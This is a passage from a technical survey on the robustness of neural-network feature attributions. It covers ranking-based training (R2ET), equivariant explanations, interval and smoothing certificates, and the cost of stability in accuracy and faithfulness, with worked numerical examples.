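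However, the sum of the gaps can be large even when one gap is narrow. The scores (1.0, 0.95, 0) have a total gap of 1.05, while (0.8, 0.4, 0.4) have a total of only 0.8, yet the first set's top two features are much easier to swap. A variant called R2ET-mm therefore counts only the closest pairs on either side of the boundary.

R2ET preserves the feature ranking from the previous training step or from an already trained network. It has no information about which features ought to be at the top, so it preserves that ranking even if it doesn't make sense.

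The link to certified robustness, meaning a mathematical guarantee against any attack of limited size, comes from a second result. No feature ranking can change if the input moves by less than the smallest value, over all pairs, of

(Iᵢ − Iⱼ) / max ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖,

where Hᵢ is row i of the Hessian and the maximum covers the whole neighbourhood. In the sine model at x₂ = 0, the slopes are 1 and 2, so the gap is 1, and ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖ never exceeds 80. The features therefore can't swap within a distance of 1/80, or 0.0125. They actually swap at about 0.026.

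This ratio does not depend on the scale of the explanation. Chen and colleagues found it harder to train on, so R2ET raises the gaps and lowers the curvature separately, and it measures the curvature only around the training example. This should increase the guaranteed distance, but the distance itself remains unknown, so the paper's claim of a certified guarantee against all attacks is too strong.

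The experiments with R2ET covered three tabular datasets, three image datasets and two datasets of brain networks represented as graphs. A ranking attack was designed to close the gaps in importance between the top features and the rest, and a distance attack was designed to move the explanation as far as possible. The distance attack often had little effect on the top features. On ADHD, one of the brain datasets, an ordinary network kept 81.1 per cent of its top features under the distance attack but only 45.5 per cent under the ranking attack. Testing with only a distance attack can therefore make a top-k list look much more stable than it is.

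The next table gives the percentage of the top k features that stayed in the top k after the ranking attack, with k = 8 for tabular data and k = 50 for the rest.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Softplus | Hessian penalty | Gap term only | R2ET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (tabular) | 87.6 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 97.5 | 92.1 |
| Bank (tabular) | 83.0 | 95.4 | 78.4 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| COMPAS (tabular) | 84.2 | 99.5 | 82.6 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
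| MNIST (images) | 59.0 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 66.5 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 67.3 | 75.0 |
| ROCT (medical images) | 71.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 79.4 | 79.3 |
| ADHD (graphs) | 45.5 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 71.6 |
| BP (graphs) | 69.4 | 68.7 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 71.5 |

For ROCT, the scores are for 512 units inside the network rather than for pixels. The Hessian-penalised network for BP predicted noticeably worse than the others, so its 75.0 can't be fairly compared with their results.

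Combining the two terms clearly helped only on ADHD. On MNIST, the Hessian penalty alone did almost as well. On the tabular data, the gap term or softplus was enough, and adding the Hessian penalty to the gap term lowered the result on Bank by almost 20 points. Chen and colleagues recommend dropping the Hessian term when there are few features. Excluding the weak network for BP, the best of the four R2ET variants beat the best competitor by a statistically significant margin on four of the eight datasets. On COMPAS, plain softplus was significantly better than all four variants.

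Further measurements support the focus on gaps. Chen and colleagues counted how many steps an attacker needed to swap the first pair of features in each example. For R2ET on COMPAS, this number correlated at 0.89 with the average gap and only 0.06 with the Hessian norm. The correlation with the gap was weaker on the larger inputs, at 0.64 on ADHD and 0.50 on BP, but still much higher than the correlation with the Hessian norm.

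### When the explanation should move

All these measures compare explanations feature by feature, which goes wrong if the input moves. Suppose a row of three pixels has the scores (5, 1, 0). If we flip the row, a correct explanation becomes (0, 1, 5), but its cosine similarity to the original is only 0.04. The right requirement here is equivariance, meaning that the explanation changes in the same way as the input. For a transformation t, such as a flip or a rotation,

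g(t(x)) = t(g(x)).

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, a preprint from July 2026, train for this property. They object that earlier methods align gradient-based heatmaps, which may not be faithful. Their explanation is instead an ordered list of image regions, which the program builds by testing the model:

1. It divides the image into 16 regions and starts with a black image.
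2. It adds the region that most improves a combined score. The score is high if the visible regions alone support the predicted class, the model is confident, and the rest of the image no longer supports that class.
3. It repeats this until the visible regions give the predicted class a score of at least 0.7.
4. It transforms both the image and the list, so that a region on the left of the original becomes the matching region on the right of a flipped copy.

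The transformed list then serves as the target for the transformed image. At each step, q* is the combined score after adding the target region, and q is the combined score after adding some other region. The penalty averages max(0, q − q* + m) over all steps and all other regions, where m is a margin. It is zero if the target region's score is always higher by at least m. A second term requires the complete list to reach the 0.7 threshold on the transformed image too. Both terms use only the model's outputs, so training needs no second derivatives.

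The method applies the penalty only to images that the model classifies correctly and confidently, and only if the selected regions are small. "Correctly" means the prediction matches the label, so the filter assumes that the labels are right.

On ImageNet-100 with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the stability score rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell by 0.28 points to 93.32 per cent. On the larger ViT-L/16, stability rose from 0.15 to 0.23 and accuracy fell by 0.27 points. Two earlier methods that align heatmaps had stability scores of 0.14 and 0.13 on ViT-B/16 and lowered accuracy by at least a point.

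The stability score is the area shared by the regions selected before and after a flip, divided by the total area they cover. If they together cover more than two thirds of the image, a penalty factor lowers the score. Two sets of regions that each fill 55 per cent of the image and overlap on 40 per cent of it have a ratio of 0.57, which the penalty reduces to 0.17. Two sets that each fill 31 per cent and overlap on 17 per cent score higher, at 0.38, although a smaller share of their total area overlaps. Training reduced the average area of the selected regions from 55 per cent of the image to between 24 and 37 per cent, depending on the table in the preprint. Some of the increase in stability may therefore come simply from smaller regions.

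Jiao and colleagues also varied the penalty weight λ on ViT-B/16:

| λ | Accuracy (%) | Stability | Insertion | Area (%) | Hits the object | Share inside the object's box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.60 | 0.14 | 0.450 | 55.01 | 0.824 | 0.551 |
| 0.01 | 93.46 | 0.29 | 0.705 | 24.31 | 0.874 | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | 93.32 | 0.27 | 0.684 | 24.48 | 0.891 | 0.683 |
| 0.50 | 93.16 | 0.27 | 0.641 | 29.88 | 0.884 | 0.664 |
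| 1.00 | 92.82 | 0.34 | 0.706 | 28.99 | 0.917 | 0.710 |

Insertion measures how quickly the prediction recovers as the selected regions appear. The last two columns compare the regions with a box that a person drew around the object.

Even the smallest weight doubled the stability score, and it lowered accuracy by 0.14 points. A weight of 0.01 gave better results for accuracy, stability, insertion and area than the 0.10 that Jiao and colleagues favour. In their table, a weight of 1.00 gave the best value for every measure except accuracy and area, although they warn that it may destabilise other measures.

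All these explanation scores use the same region search as the training, which favours the method. When Jiao and colleagues instead located the object with a gradient-based heatmap, the results were mixed. The accuracy results depend less on the search. On rotated, cropped, warped and rescaled ImageNet photographs, average accuracy rose by 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 points for ConvNeXt-B, another convolutional network. The preprint seems unfinished, since it still contains a note to check the name of a metric.

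### Which measure for which use

Plain distance suits people who read the scores as amounts. An engineer who wants to know how much the output rises when a feature rises by one unit needs the size of the slope, and a model that halves every slope gives a different answer. Cosine similarity is better for a heatmap that software rescales before display, though correlation is better still if the scores vary only slightly around a common level. Kendall's τ counts every pair of features equally, so it suits a short table whose whole order matters. It is less suitable for a photograph, where most pairs consist of pixels that viewers ignore.

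When users see an explanation as a list of main reasons, its stability should be measured by top-k overlap, with k set to the number of reasons shown, and tested with attacks designed to change the ranking. If the input has moved in a known way, the explanation has to be moved back before any of these comparisons makes sense.

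## Proven limits on how far an explanation can move

The stability results so far all come from attacks or random noise, so a better search might still find a more damaging input. A proof limits how much the explanation can change for any input within a stated range. A certificate is such a proof for one particular input.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) lists three possible results for a program that tries to prove a prediction stable: a proof, a counterexample, or neither. The same applies to explanations, so those that haven't been proved stable aren't necessarily unstable.

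### From a range of inputs to a range of gradients

In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, a preprint that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) calculate such limits for gradient explanations:

1. Each feature xᵢ becomes an interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. Together the intervals form a box of possible inputs.
2. The forward pass computes a lower and an upper limit for the value of every unit, layer by layer.
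3. These values determine a lower and an upper limit for the slope of each unit's activation.
4. The backward pass multiplies and adds slopes as usual, but with intervals in place of single numbers. It ends with an interval for every component of the gradient.

In the one-unit network f(x) = 3 softplus(2x), with β = 1 and x between −0.1 and 0.1, the unit receives 2x, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The slope of softplus therefore lies between 0.450 and 0.550. Multiplying by the weights 3 and 2 gives the whole network a slope between about 2.70 and 3.30.

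The width of the interval is δ, here about 0.60. With several features, each has its own width:

δᵢ = largest value of ∂f/∂xᵢ in the box − smallest value of ∂f/∂xᵢ in the box

The scores of feature i at any two inputs in the box therefore differ by at most δᵢ. In the example, the slope at x = 0 is 3, so the explanation there can move by at most 0.30 in either direction.

The intervals can also rule out an attack meant to make the explanation resemble a target heatmap. For each feature, the program picks the value in the interval closest to the target. If the resulting explanation still differs from the target by more than a chosen threshold, no input in the box can make the attack succeed. To rule out large changes in general, the program instead picks the value farthest from the original explanation.

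The method works for ReLU networks because it needs no second derivatives. A unit's slope is 1 if its input interval lies above zero, 0 if it lies below, and anywhere from 0 to 1 if the interval contains zero. The method limits the total change within a box even where the rate of change has no limit. For example, the two-unit ReLU network discussed earlier has no upper limit on its stability ratio, but δ is 1.41 for both features in any box centred on the origin.

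### Why the limits are sound but loose

The limits are sound, meaning that the true gradient never lies outside them. But they can be much too wide. Consider

f(x) = 3 softplus(2x) − 3 softplus(−2x),

which is an elaborate way of writing 6x. Its slope is always 6, so its true δ is zero. Each of the two units contributes between 2.70 and 3.30 to the slope when x is between −0.1 and 0.1, and the interval method adds these up to get a range from 5.40 to 6.60. The computed δ is 1.20. In reality, one contribution rises exactly as the other falls, but the intervals keep no record that both depend on the same x. In a deep network, these errors accumulate from layer to layer.

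Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, reduce the problem by using straight lines instead of constants as limits. In the example, a rising line can bound one unit's slope and a falling line the other's. The lines cancel when added, which leaves a δ of less than 0.01. Shi, Wang and colleagues wanted the largest slope of a network's output, but their method also computes the lower and upper limits on each slope that δ requires. Exact methods exist too, but the one they describe for ReLU networks handles only tens of units.

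Wicker and colleagues chose plain intervals for speed. Calculating the limits takes about as much computation as four forward passes, and they could apply the method to convolutional networks with over half a million parameters.

### Training on the width

The training loss, which they call the gradient certification loss, is

L(f(x), y) + α D(x, θ, ε_t, γ_t).

D is the sum of the computed δᵢ over all features, and α is the penalty weight, the counterpart of λ in other methods. ε_t is how far each feature may move during training, and γ_t similarly limits changes to the model's weights. When γ_t is zero, the penalty covers only input changes.

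Like worst-case training, this penalty covers a whole region around each example, but it doesn't need a search. In worst-case training, a search that misses the largest change makes the penalty too small. Loose intervals make D too large instead, so D is still a valid upper limit on the true change, and lowering D always lowers that limit.

If D is zero, every δᵢ is zero, so every slope is constant throughout the box and the output is linear there. If the boxes around neighbouring training examples overlap, the output must have the same slopes in both. Wicker and colleagues show the extreme case on a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons. As they increased the range, the curved boundary between the classes straightened until the classifier was linear everywhere, although no straight line separates the half-moons.

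The reverse doesn't hold, because a linear function can have a positive D, as 6x shows. The penalty therefore favours networks whose stability the interval method can easily prove, and can penalise a network that is already perfectly stable.

Like other distance penalties, D also falls when training merely shrinks all the class scores.

### Results on six datasets

Wicker and colleagues used two tables of financial data, the handwritten digits of MNIST and three sets of small medical images. The financial datasets were Adult, which concerns people's incomes, and German Credit. The attacker tried to move gender into the five highest-scoring features. Training with the new loss caused no drop in accuracy on these tables, and it was the only method that produced certificates there. (They also flipped some of the labels to see whether explanations would reveal the resulting bias.)

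Accuracy fell more on images. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, test accuracy fell by about 2 per cent for every 0.01 added to ε_t. An increase of 0.01 is about two and a half brightness levels, so protecting against shifts of eight levels, the size Ghorbani and colleagues used on photographs, would lower accuracy by roughly 6 per cent if the trend continued.

For the medical images, they trained with an ε_t of 0.01 and tested with shifts of up to 0.025:

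| Dataset | Images | Accuracy lost (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | Grey chest X-rays | 3 |
| DermaMNIST | Colour photographs of skin conditions | 5 |
| BloodMNIST | Colour images of blood cells | 20 |

On BloodMNIST, the share of test images with a certificate rose from 0 to 73 per cent, but accuracy fell. Wicker and colleagues think better settings could reduce this loss. They report the BloodMNIST result only in an appendix, and it weakens the impression that certificates lower accuracy by only a few per cent.

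On PneumoniaMNIST, an ordinarily trained network resisted the attacks well, but the method could certify almost none of its explanations. Either the attacks missed something or the intervals were too loose, and these results don't show which.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons with other training methods. On MNIST and PneumoniaMNIST, a Hessian penalty and worst-case training both improved resistance to attacks, but among the alternatives to the gradient certification loss, only a penalty on the size of the gradient led to a meaningful number of certificates. The gradient certification loss has a large lead partly because it directly minimises the quantity that the certificate uses. A network trained with a Hessian penalty could be just as stable, even if its stability cannot be proved with intervals.

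A certificate's usefulness also depends on the threshold. For untargeted attacks on MNIST, Wicker and colleagues divided the length of the farthest possible explanation by the length of the original, and treated a ratio below 2 as safe after inspecting the heatmaps. This threshold is lenient, because reversing the sign of every score gives a ratio of only 1.

### When the weights change

The second guarantee concerns the model rather than the input. Someone who can edit a model may want to hide its reliance on gender or race by altering its explanations while leaving its accuracy intact. To rule this out for small edits, Wicker and colleagues replace each weight W with the interval

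[W − γ|W|, W + γ|W|]

and carry these intervals through the same two passes.

For f(x) = 3 softplus(2x) at x = 0, a γ of 0.025 lets the weight 3 vary between 2.925 and 3.075 and the weight 2 between 1.95 and 2.05. Softplus has a slope of 0.5 at zero regardless of the weights, so the network's slope lies between 2.85 and 3.15, and δ is 0.30.

The program now has to multiply intervals by intervals, and its shortcut makes the result wider than necessary. For [1, 3] and [2, 4], the possible products run from 2 to 12, but the shortcut gives 0 to 12. The paper describes the shortcut as exact unless one of the intervals is centred on zero, which this example contradicts. The certificates are still valid because the shortcut never makes an interval too narrow.

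In the medical experiments, they trained with a γ_t of 0.01 and tested with changes of up to 2.5 per cent of each weight. They give no guarantee beyond this range, and point out that some larger change will always corrupt the gradient. Because the range is proportional to the weight, a weight of zero can't change at all, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who adds a missing connection. Poisoned training data also change the weights, but may change them by more than 2.5 per cent.

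### Which networks the method can handle

Wicker and colleagues assume that every layer is affine, meaning it computes weighted sums and adds constants, as fully connected and convolutional layers do. They exclude pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values, and batch normalisation, which rescales values. They also assume that the activation function is monotonic, so its largest and smallest values lie at the ends of the input interval. Functions with a limited number of peaks and troughs require splitting the interval at those points.

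Bounding the slope of the activation requires the same care. The S-shaped function tanh rises everywhere, but its slope is 0.42 at inputs of −1 and 1 and reaches 1 at zero, so checking only the ends of that interval would give a wrong limit.

The bigger obstacle is network size. For VGG16, a large image network from 2014, the errors from this kind of approximation accumulate until the certificates are useless. Vision transformers are also difficult because their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so the layers are not affine.

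### Certificates for larger models

Later methods work on larger models by certifying a smoothed explanation, averaged over many noisy copies of the input, instead of the plain gradient. They need no information about the network's layers. The idea is older than the interval method. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, trace it to a 2019 paper by Levine, Singla and Feizi, which guaranteed a minimum top-k overlap.

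Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, average the explanation over a ball of radius r around the input. When the input moves, the old and new balls overlap, and only the parts outside the overlap can change the average. From this they derive a minimum cosine similarity between the two smoothed explanations:

T = ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + M² V²)

Here h is the smoothed explanation, M is the largest possible size of the unsmoothed one, and V is the volume that lies in only one of the balls, divided by the volume of a single ball. The method took about 15 seconds per image for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The reported minimum was only 0.17 to 0.30, which would allow an explanation to turn by more than 70 degrees.

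Even these figures are doubtful, because a small example contradicts the theorem. Let a function of one feature rise from 0 to 1 between x = −1 and x = 0, stay at 1 until x = 1, and fall back to 0 at x = 2. With a radius of 1, the average slope is 0.5 at x = 0 and −0.5 at x = 1. The cosine similarity of these two explanations is therefore −1, but the formula gives a minimum of 0.45. The formula covers a change at right angles to the original explanation but does not include a change in the opposite direction, which is more harmful. After correcting this, there is no guarantee unless T exceeds 0.71, and none of the values reported for MNIST or ImageNet does. Wang and Kong ran 200,000 attacks on MNIST at each setting without breaking the limit, which is good evidence but not a proof.

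Anani and colleagues mark each pixel as inside or outside the top K per cent in 100 noisy copies of the image, and certify the pixel if it falls on the same side consistently enough. A certified pixel's classification in the smoothed map then stays the same, with 99.9 per cent confidence, for any change to the image up to a certain size. This guarantee is statistical, unlike an interval certificate, which is certain.

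One study tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet models, including a vision transformer, with 100 images. It could certify almost no pixels for plain and integrated gradients at the input. The best results came from layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes. At the network's last spatial layer, plain gradients on ResNet-18 had a high share of certified pixels, but only because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image.

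The certified changes are very small. The standard radius was 0.10, in Euclidean distance over the whole image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading this change evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image shifts each value by about 0.07 brightness levels on the 0 to 255 scale. The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues could shift every value by 8 levels.

For networks that classify graphs, such as molecules, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, use voting to obtain a guarantee without statistical uncertainty. They assign every possible edge to one of several groups and build one subgraph around the real edges of each group. Adding or deleting an edge alters only one subgraph, and therefore at most one vote on the prediction and on which edges matter most to it. On one artificial dataset, the explanation was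 certain to keep at least 2 of the 5 truly important edges when an attacker changed 6.2 edges on average. In the settings that usually worked best, each subgraph also includes 20 to 40 per cent of all possible edges. For a graph of 1,000 nodes, that is 100,000 to 200,000 edges per subgraph, so large graphs could require a lot of computation.

Several other recent "verified" or "stable" explanations come with guarantees about the prediction, so the explanation itself could still change completely for a neighbouring input. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, prove that changing a selected set of pixels cannot turn one predicted class into another, such as a stop sign into a speed limit. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), stability means that the prediction stays the same when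 more features are added to the explanation.

Proofs about predictions have progressed further than proofs about explanations. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), programs can routinely certify the predictions of moderately large convolutional networks, but transformers remain difficult. A certificate for a gradient has to bound the backward pass as well as the forward pass. In July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still listed certified limits on changes in feature attributions as future work.

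## What stability costs in accuracy, faithfulness and training time

Attacks and certificates measure how stable an explanation is, but not what a user gives up for that stability. For the sine model, we can calculate the loss of accuracy exactly.

### The price of a smaller ripple

Suppose the truth is x₁ + 0.05 sin(40 x₂) and training can change only the height a of the ripple in the model

f(x) = x₁ + a sin(40 x₂).

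The model's error at any point is (0.05 − a) sin(40 x₂). If x₂ is spread evenly over whole periods, the squared sine averages ½, so the mean squared error is ½(0.05 − a)². The second derivative is −1,600 a sin(40 x₂), and its mean square is ½ × 2,560,000 a². Training with a curvature penalty therefore minimises

½(0.05 − a)² + λ × ½ × 2,560,000 a².

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the formula for the ripple height stated earlier:

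−(0.05 − a) + 2,560,000 λ a = 0, so a = 0.05 / (1 + 2,560,000 λ).

| λ × 2,560,000 | Ripple height a | Largest stability ratio | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 80 | 0 |
| 1/9 | 0.045 | 72 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 40 | 0.00031 |
| 3 | 0.0125 | 20 | 0.00070 |
| 9 | 0.005 | 8 | 0.00101 |

Removing all of the ripple would raise the error to 0.00125. Removing a tenth of it adds only 1 per cent of that amount, and removing half adds 25 per cent. A light penalty therefore adds little error even when the ripple is real, but each further gain in stability adds more error than the last.

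The number 2,560,000 is 40 to the fourth power. For a broad wave, sin(2x₂), the corresponding number is 2 to the fourth power, or 16, so a penalty that halves the fine ripple shrinks the broad wave by less than 0.001 per cent. The accuracy a model loses depends on how much of the fine detail in the data is real.

A smoothness penalty can sometimes improve both accuracy and stability. Suppose the true function is x₁ alone, and the ripple appears in the training data only because the sample is small. Ordinary training fits the ripple and has an error of 0.00125 on new data. With λ = 1/2,560,000, the error falls to 0.00031 and the explanation becomes twice as stable.

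Real data usually contain both kinds of detail. If the true ripple is 0.03 high and chance adds another 0.02, ordinary training has an error of 0.0002 on new data. As λ increases, the error falls to zero at a = 0.03, then rises back to 0.0002 at a = 0.01. By then the largest stability ratio has dropped from 80 to 16 with no net loss of accuracy. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola saw this pattern on small tabular datasets in 2018, where moderate penalties often raised accuracy and strong ones lowered it.

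### Seven networks compared in May 2026

Mehrpanah and colleagues compared ordinary training with six alternatives on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. They trained a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, both from scratch.

To measure sensitivity, they rescaled the explanations of the original and altered images to length 1 and searched for the small change to the image that moved the explanations furthest apart. The distance between them lies between 0 and 2 and depends only on direction, so a network can't lower it by shrinking its gradients. A distance of 0.61 is a turn of about 35 degrees, and 0.10 is about 6 degrees. The table gives averages over 500 images for the plain gradient.

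| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77 | 0.61 | 67 | 0.11 |
| Smoother activation during training | 75 | 0.10 | 63 | 0.07 |
| Smoother activation after training | 10 | 0.00 | 59 | 0.06 |
| Explicit penalty | 84 | 0.11 | 74 | 0.08 |
| Worst-case training on predictions | 78 | 0.21 | 68 | 0.08 |
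| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79 | 0.30 | 66 | 0.10 |
| Large learning rate | 83 | 0.10 | 73 | 0.07 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation resembles worst-case training, except that it searches for the most harmful small change to the parameters rather than to the input. The learning rate, η, sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

The explicit penalty gave the highest accuracy but made training about four times slower. A large learning rate gave almost the same accuracy, matched the penalty on sensitivity and took no extra time per step. The other two methods, worst-case training and sharpness-aware minimisation, each need a second backward pass.

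The ResNet-50 whose ReLU activations were replaced with softplus after training has the most stable explanations in the table, but its accuracy is 10 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes. At an input of zero, softplus with β = 1 returns 0.69 instead of ReLU's zero, and the later layers weren't trained on such inputs. Dombrowski and colleagues avoided this loss of accuracy in 2019 by using the smoothed copy only for the explanation. However, if the copy is smoothed as heavily as this one, the explanations come from a network that can't tell the classes apart.

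### What the comparison leaves open

Although Mehrpanah and colleagues call the explicit method curvature regularisation, its formula penalises the input gradient:

Ω = ‖∇ₓ log p_y‖²,

where p_y is the probability of the correct class. Since the prediction loss is −log p_y, this is double backpropagation. The comparison includes neither the Hessian penalty of Dombrowski and colleagues nor training against the worst change in the explanation, so a large learning rate may or may not match those.

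The penalty's seven-point accuracy gain was over a weak baseline, and it may add nothing to a strong one. Training stopped once the training loss reached a set threshold, so that all the networks fitted the data about equally well. The ordinary network reached 77 per cent, far below what the dataset allows. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, a smaller ResNet-18, also trained from scratch, reached 96.3 per cent on the same ten classes.

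The baseline's learning rate also put it at a disadvantage. Mehrpanah and colleagues used 0.005 for ordinary training of the ResNet-50 and for every method except the last, which used 0.5. They chose the low rate because several of the methods failed to train at higher rates. An engineer who has tuned the learning rate for accuracy may therefore already have part of the benefit.

The sensitivity figures have a more serious problem. A worst-case search should never find a smaller change than random noise of the same size, but on ResNet-50 it often did:

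| Training | Sensitivity, worst-case search | Sensitivity, random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Smoother activation after training | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Explicit penalty | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 | 0.15 |

If the noise was no larger than the attack, the search must have failed on many images for the stabilised networks, and those networks are more sensitive than reported. The penalty and the large learning rate reduced sensitivity by only about a third under noise, compared with five-sixths under the attack. The attack was weak in any case, because it could move an image by a Euclidean distance of only 1 after each pixel value had been scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour image, that is 0.0026 standard deviations each, well under one brightness level.

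The ranking did not hold on other data either. On CIFAR-10, the explicit penalty raised the sensitivity of a ResNet-18 from 0.35 to 0.57. The large learning rate lowered it to 0.24, worst-case training to 0.18 and a smoother activation during training to 0.08. On STL-10, which has few labelled images, the large learning rate barely lowered the sensitivity of a small vision transformer, from 0.69 after ordinary training to 0.65. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute this small effect to overfitting.

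### How a learning rate can smooth an explanation

A large learning rate prevents training from settling where the loss is sharply curved. Suppose that near a minimum the loss is ½hθ², where θ is a single parameter and h is the curvature. One training step changes θ to

θ − ηhθ = (1 − ηh)θ.

The parameter approaches the minimum only if the curvature h is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. If h is larger, each step overshoots by more than the last. The limit is 400 for a learning rate of 0.005 and 4 for a rate of 0.5. Training close to this limit is called training at the edge of stability.

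This is curvature with respect to the parameters, while explanations depend on curvature with respect to the input. A network of one unit, f(x) = σ(w·x), shows how the two are connected. Its gradient is σ′x with respect to the weights and σ′w with respect to the input, so

‖∇ₓf‖² = ‖∇_w f‖² × ‖w‖² / ‖x‖².

A function that changes slowly with its weights also changes slowly with its input, as long as the weights don't grow relative to the input. In deeper networks the equation becomes an inequality. Near the end of training, the curvature of the loss comes mostly from products of such gradients, so Mehrpanah and colleagues can carry the limit of 2/η over to the input:

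largest input curvature ≤ (1/c) × (2/η).

For the one-unit network, c is ‖x‖²/‖w‖². The paper assumes that c does not fall as the learning rate rises, and checks this on a three-layer network trained on MNIST.

Their proposition states that a larger learning rate η leads to lower expected input curvature, but the proof shows only that an upper bound on the curvature falls. The proof also assumes that the gap between the bound and the actual curvature shrinks as η rises, so the curvature falls by less than the bound does and could even rise. It also requires a twice-differentiable loss, which ReLU networks don't have at their kinks. The argument plausibly explains the experiments, but it can't guarantee the same result for another network.

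Training vision transformers with a single large learning rate made them diverge. Mehrpanah and colleagues traced the instability to the last layer, which receives unusually large inputs in these networks, so they used a rate of 0.01 for that layer and 0.1 for the rest of the network.

### Why attention maps do not benefit

A ViT-B/16 divides an image into 196 patches. Each attention layer scores every patch's relevance to the others, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Many explanations of transformers display these weights as a heatmap. The weights are not slopes of the output, so limiting the output's curvature doesn't limit how much they can change.

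How far an attack can change the weights depends on how concentrated they can become. The usual measure of concentration is entropy, which is highest when all weights are equal and zero when one patch has all the weight. With two patches and no restriction, an attack could change the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If the entropy can't fall below 0.673 (the maximum is 0.693), each weight must stay between 0.4 and 0.6, and the distance can't exceed 0.28.

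A large learning rate works against stability. It produces larger weight matrices and therefore larger attention scores, which softmax turns into more concentrated attention weights. Scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while scores of 5 and 0 give 0.993 and 0.007. When the weights are more concentrated, the attention maps can change more.

The experiments on Imagenette showed the same pattern. For attention rollout, which combines the weights across layers, sensitivity rose from 0.12 after ordinary training to 0.30 with the explicit penalty and 0.35 with the large learning rate. For attention flow, a related method, it rose from 0.19 to 0.40 with either the penalty or the large learning rate. Worst-case training lowered sensitivity slightly, to 0.10 for rollout and 0.16 for flow.

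Mehrpanah and colleagues then removed the normalisation, so that the weights no longer had to add up to 1. In this network the large learning rate did reduce sensitivity, from 0.29 to 0.17 for rollout and from 0.47 to 0.33 for the last layer's raw weights. But the raw weights of the ordinary softmax network already had a sensitivity of only 0.14, and an explanation that combines attention with gradients became less stable, with its sensitivity rising from 0.73 to 1.01. Removing the normalisation also worked with only one of the activation functions they tried, and it rules out reusing pretrained weights. They fairly present the change as a test of their theory.

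The ordinary softmax network's attention maps had an average entropy of 5.26, out of a possible 5.27. They were stable largely because they gave every patch nearly the same weight.

### Faithful to which change?

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that minimising sensitivity alone leads to a constant, trivial explanation. But greater stability doesn't necessarily reduce faithfulness. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measures infidelity by how badly an explanation predicts the change in the model's output when the input changes in a chosen way. It proves that if an explanation is much more sensitive to the input than the model is, its infidelity somewhere near that input must be at least as large as the difference between the two sensitivities.

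In the sine model, the slope for x₂ is +2 at x₂ = 0 and −2 at x₂ = 0.0785. Increasing x₂ by 0.157, one full period of the ripple, leaves the output unchanged from either starting point, but the gradients predict changes of +0.31 and −0.31. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.05 gives slopes of +0.27 and −0.27, which predict changes of only +0.04 and −0.04, so the smoothed explanation is both more stable and more faithful.

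For a step of 0.001 from x₂ = 0, the comparison reverses. The output rises by 0.0020, as the gradient predicts, while SmoothGrad predicts a rise of 0.0003. Whether smoothing reduces faithfulness therefore depends on the size of the change that the explanation should account for.

Published results on smoothing and faithfulness seem to conflict, perhaps because they rely on different tests. Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that SmoothGrad can become less faithful as it becomes more robust, and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods. Gan and colleagues found that their median-based smoothing slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on standard metrics but raised it significantly on robust metrics they designed. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* cites a proof that smoothing increases faithfulness under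 certain assumptions.

### Moving the cost from the explanation to the model

Training with a penalty avoids this conflict in one sense, because it changes the network and leaves the gradient exact. SmoothGrad leaves the sine model's predictions perfect, but at x₂ = 0 it reports a slope of 0.27 where the model's slope is 2. A curvature penalty can achieve the same stability by shrinking the ripple's amplitude to 0.0068. The reported slope of 0.27 is then correct for the model, but the model's predictions have a mean squared error of 0.00093.

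Tan and Tian argue that a robust model provides robust explanations without any further trade-off. This is true only once the model is robust, and making it robust can greatly reduce its accuracy. Steady predictions alone also don't guarantee robust explanations, as the sine model shows.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a position paper, takes a more optimistic view. It argues that interpretations which satisfy robustness should help uncover faithful ones, because several explanations that disagree can't all be trusted. Disagreement is evidence of a problem, but agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful. A method that always highlighted the middle of a photograph would give perfectly consistent explanations, and they would often look right because photographers tend to centre their subject.

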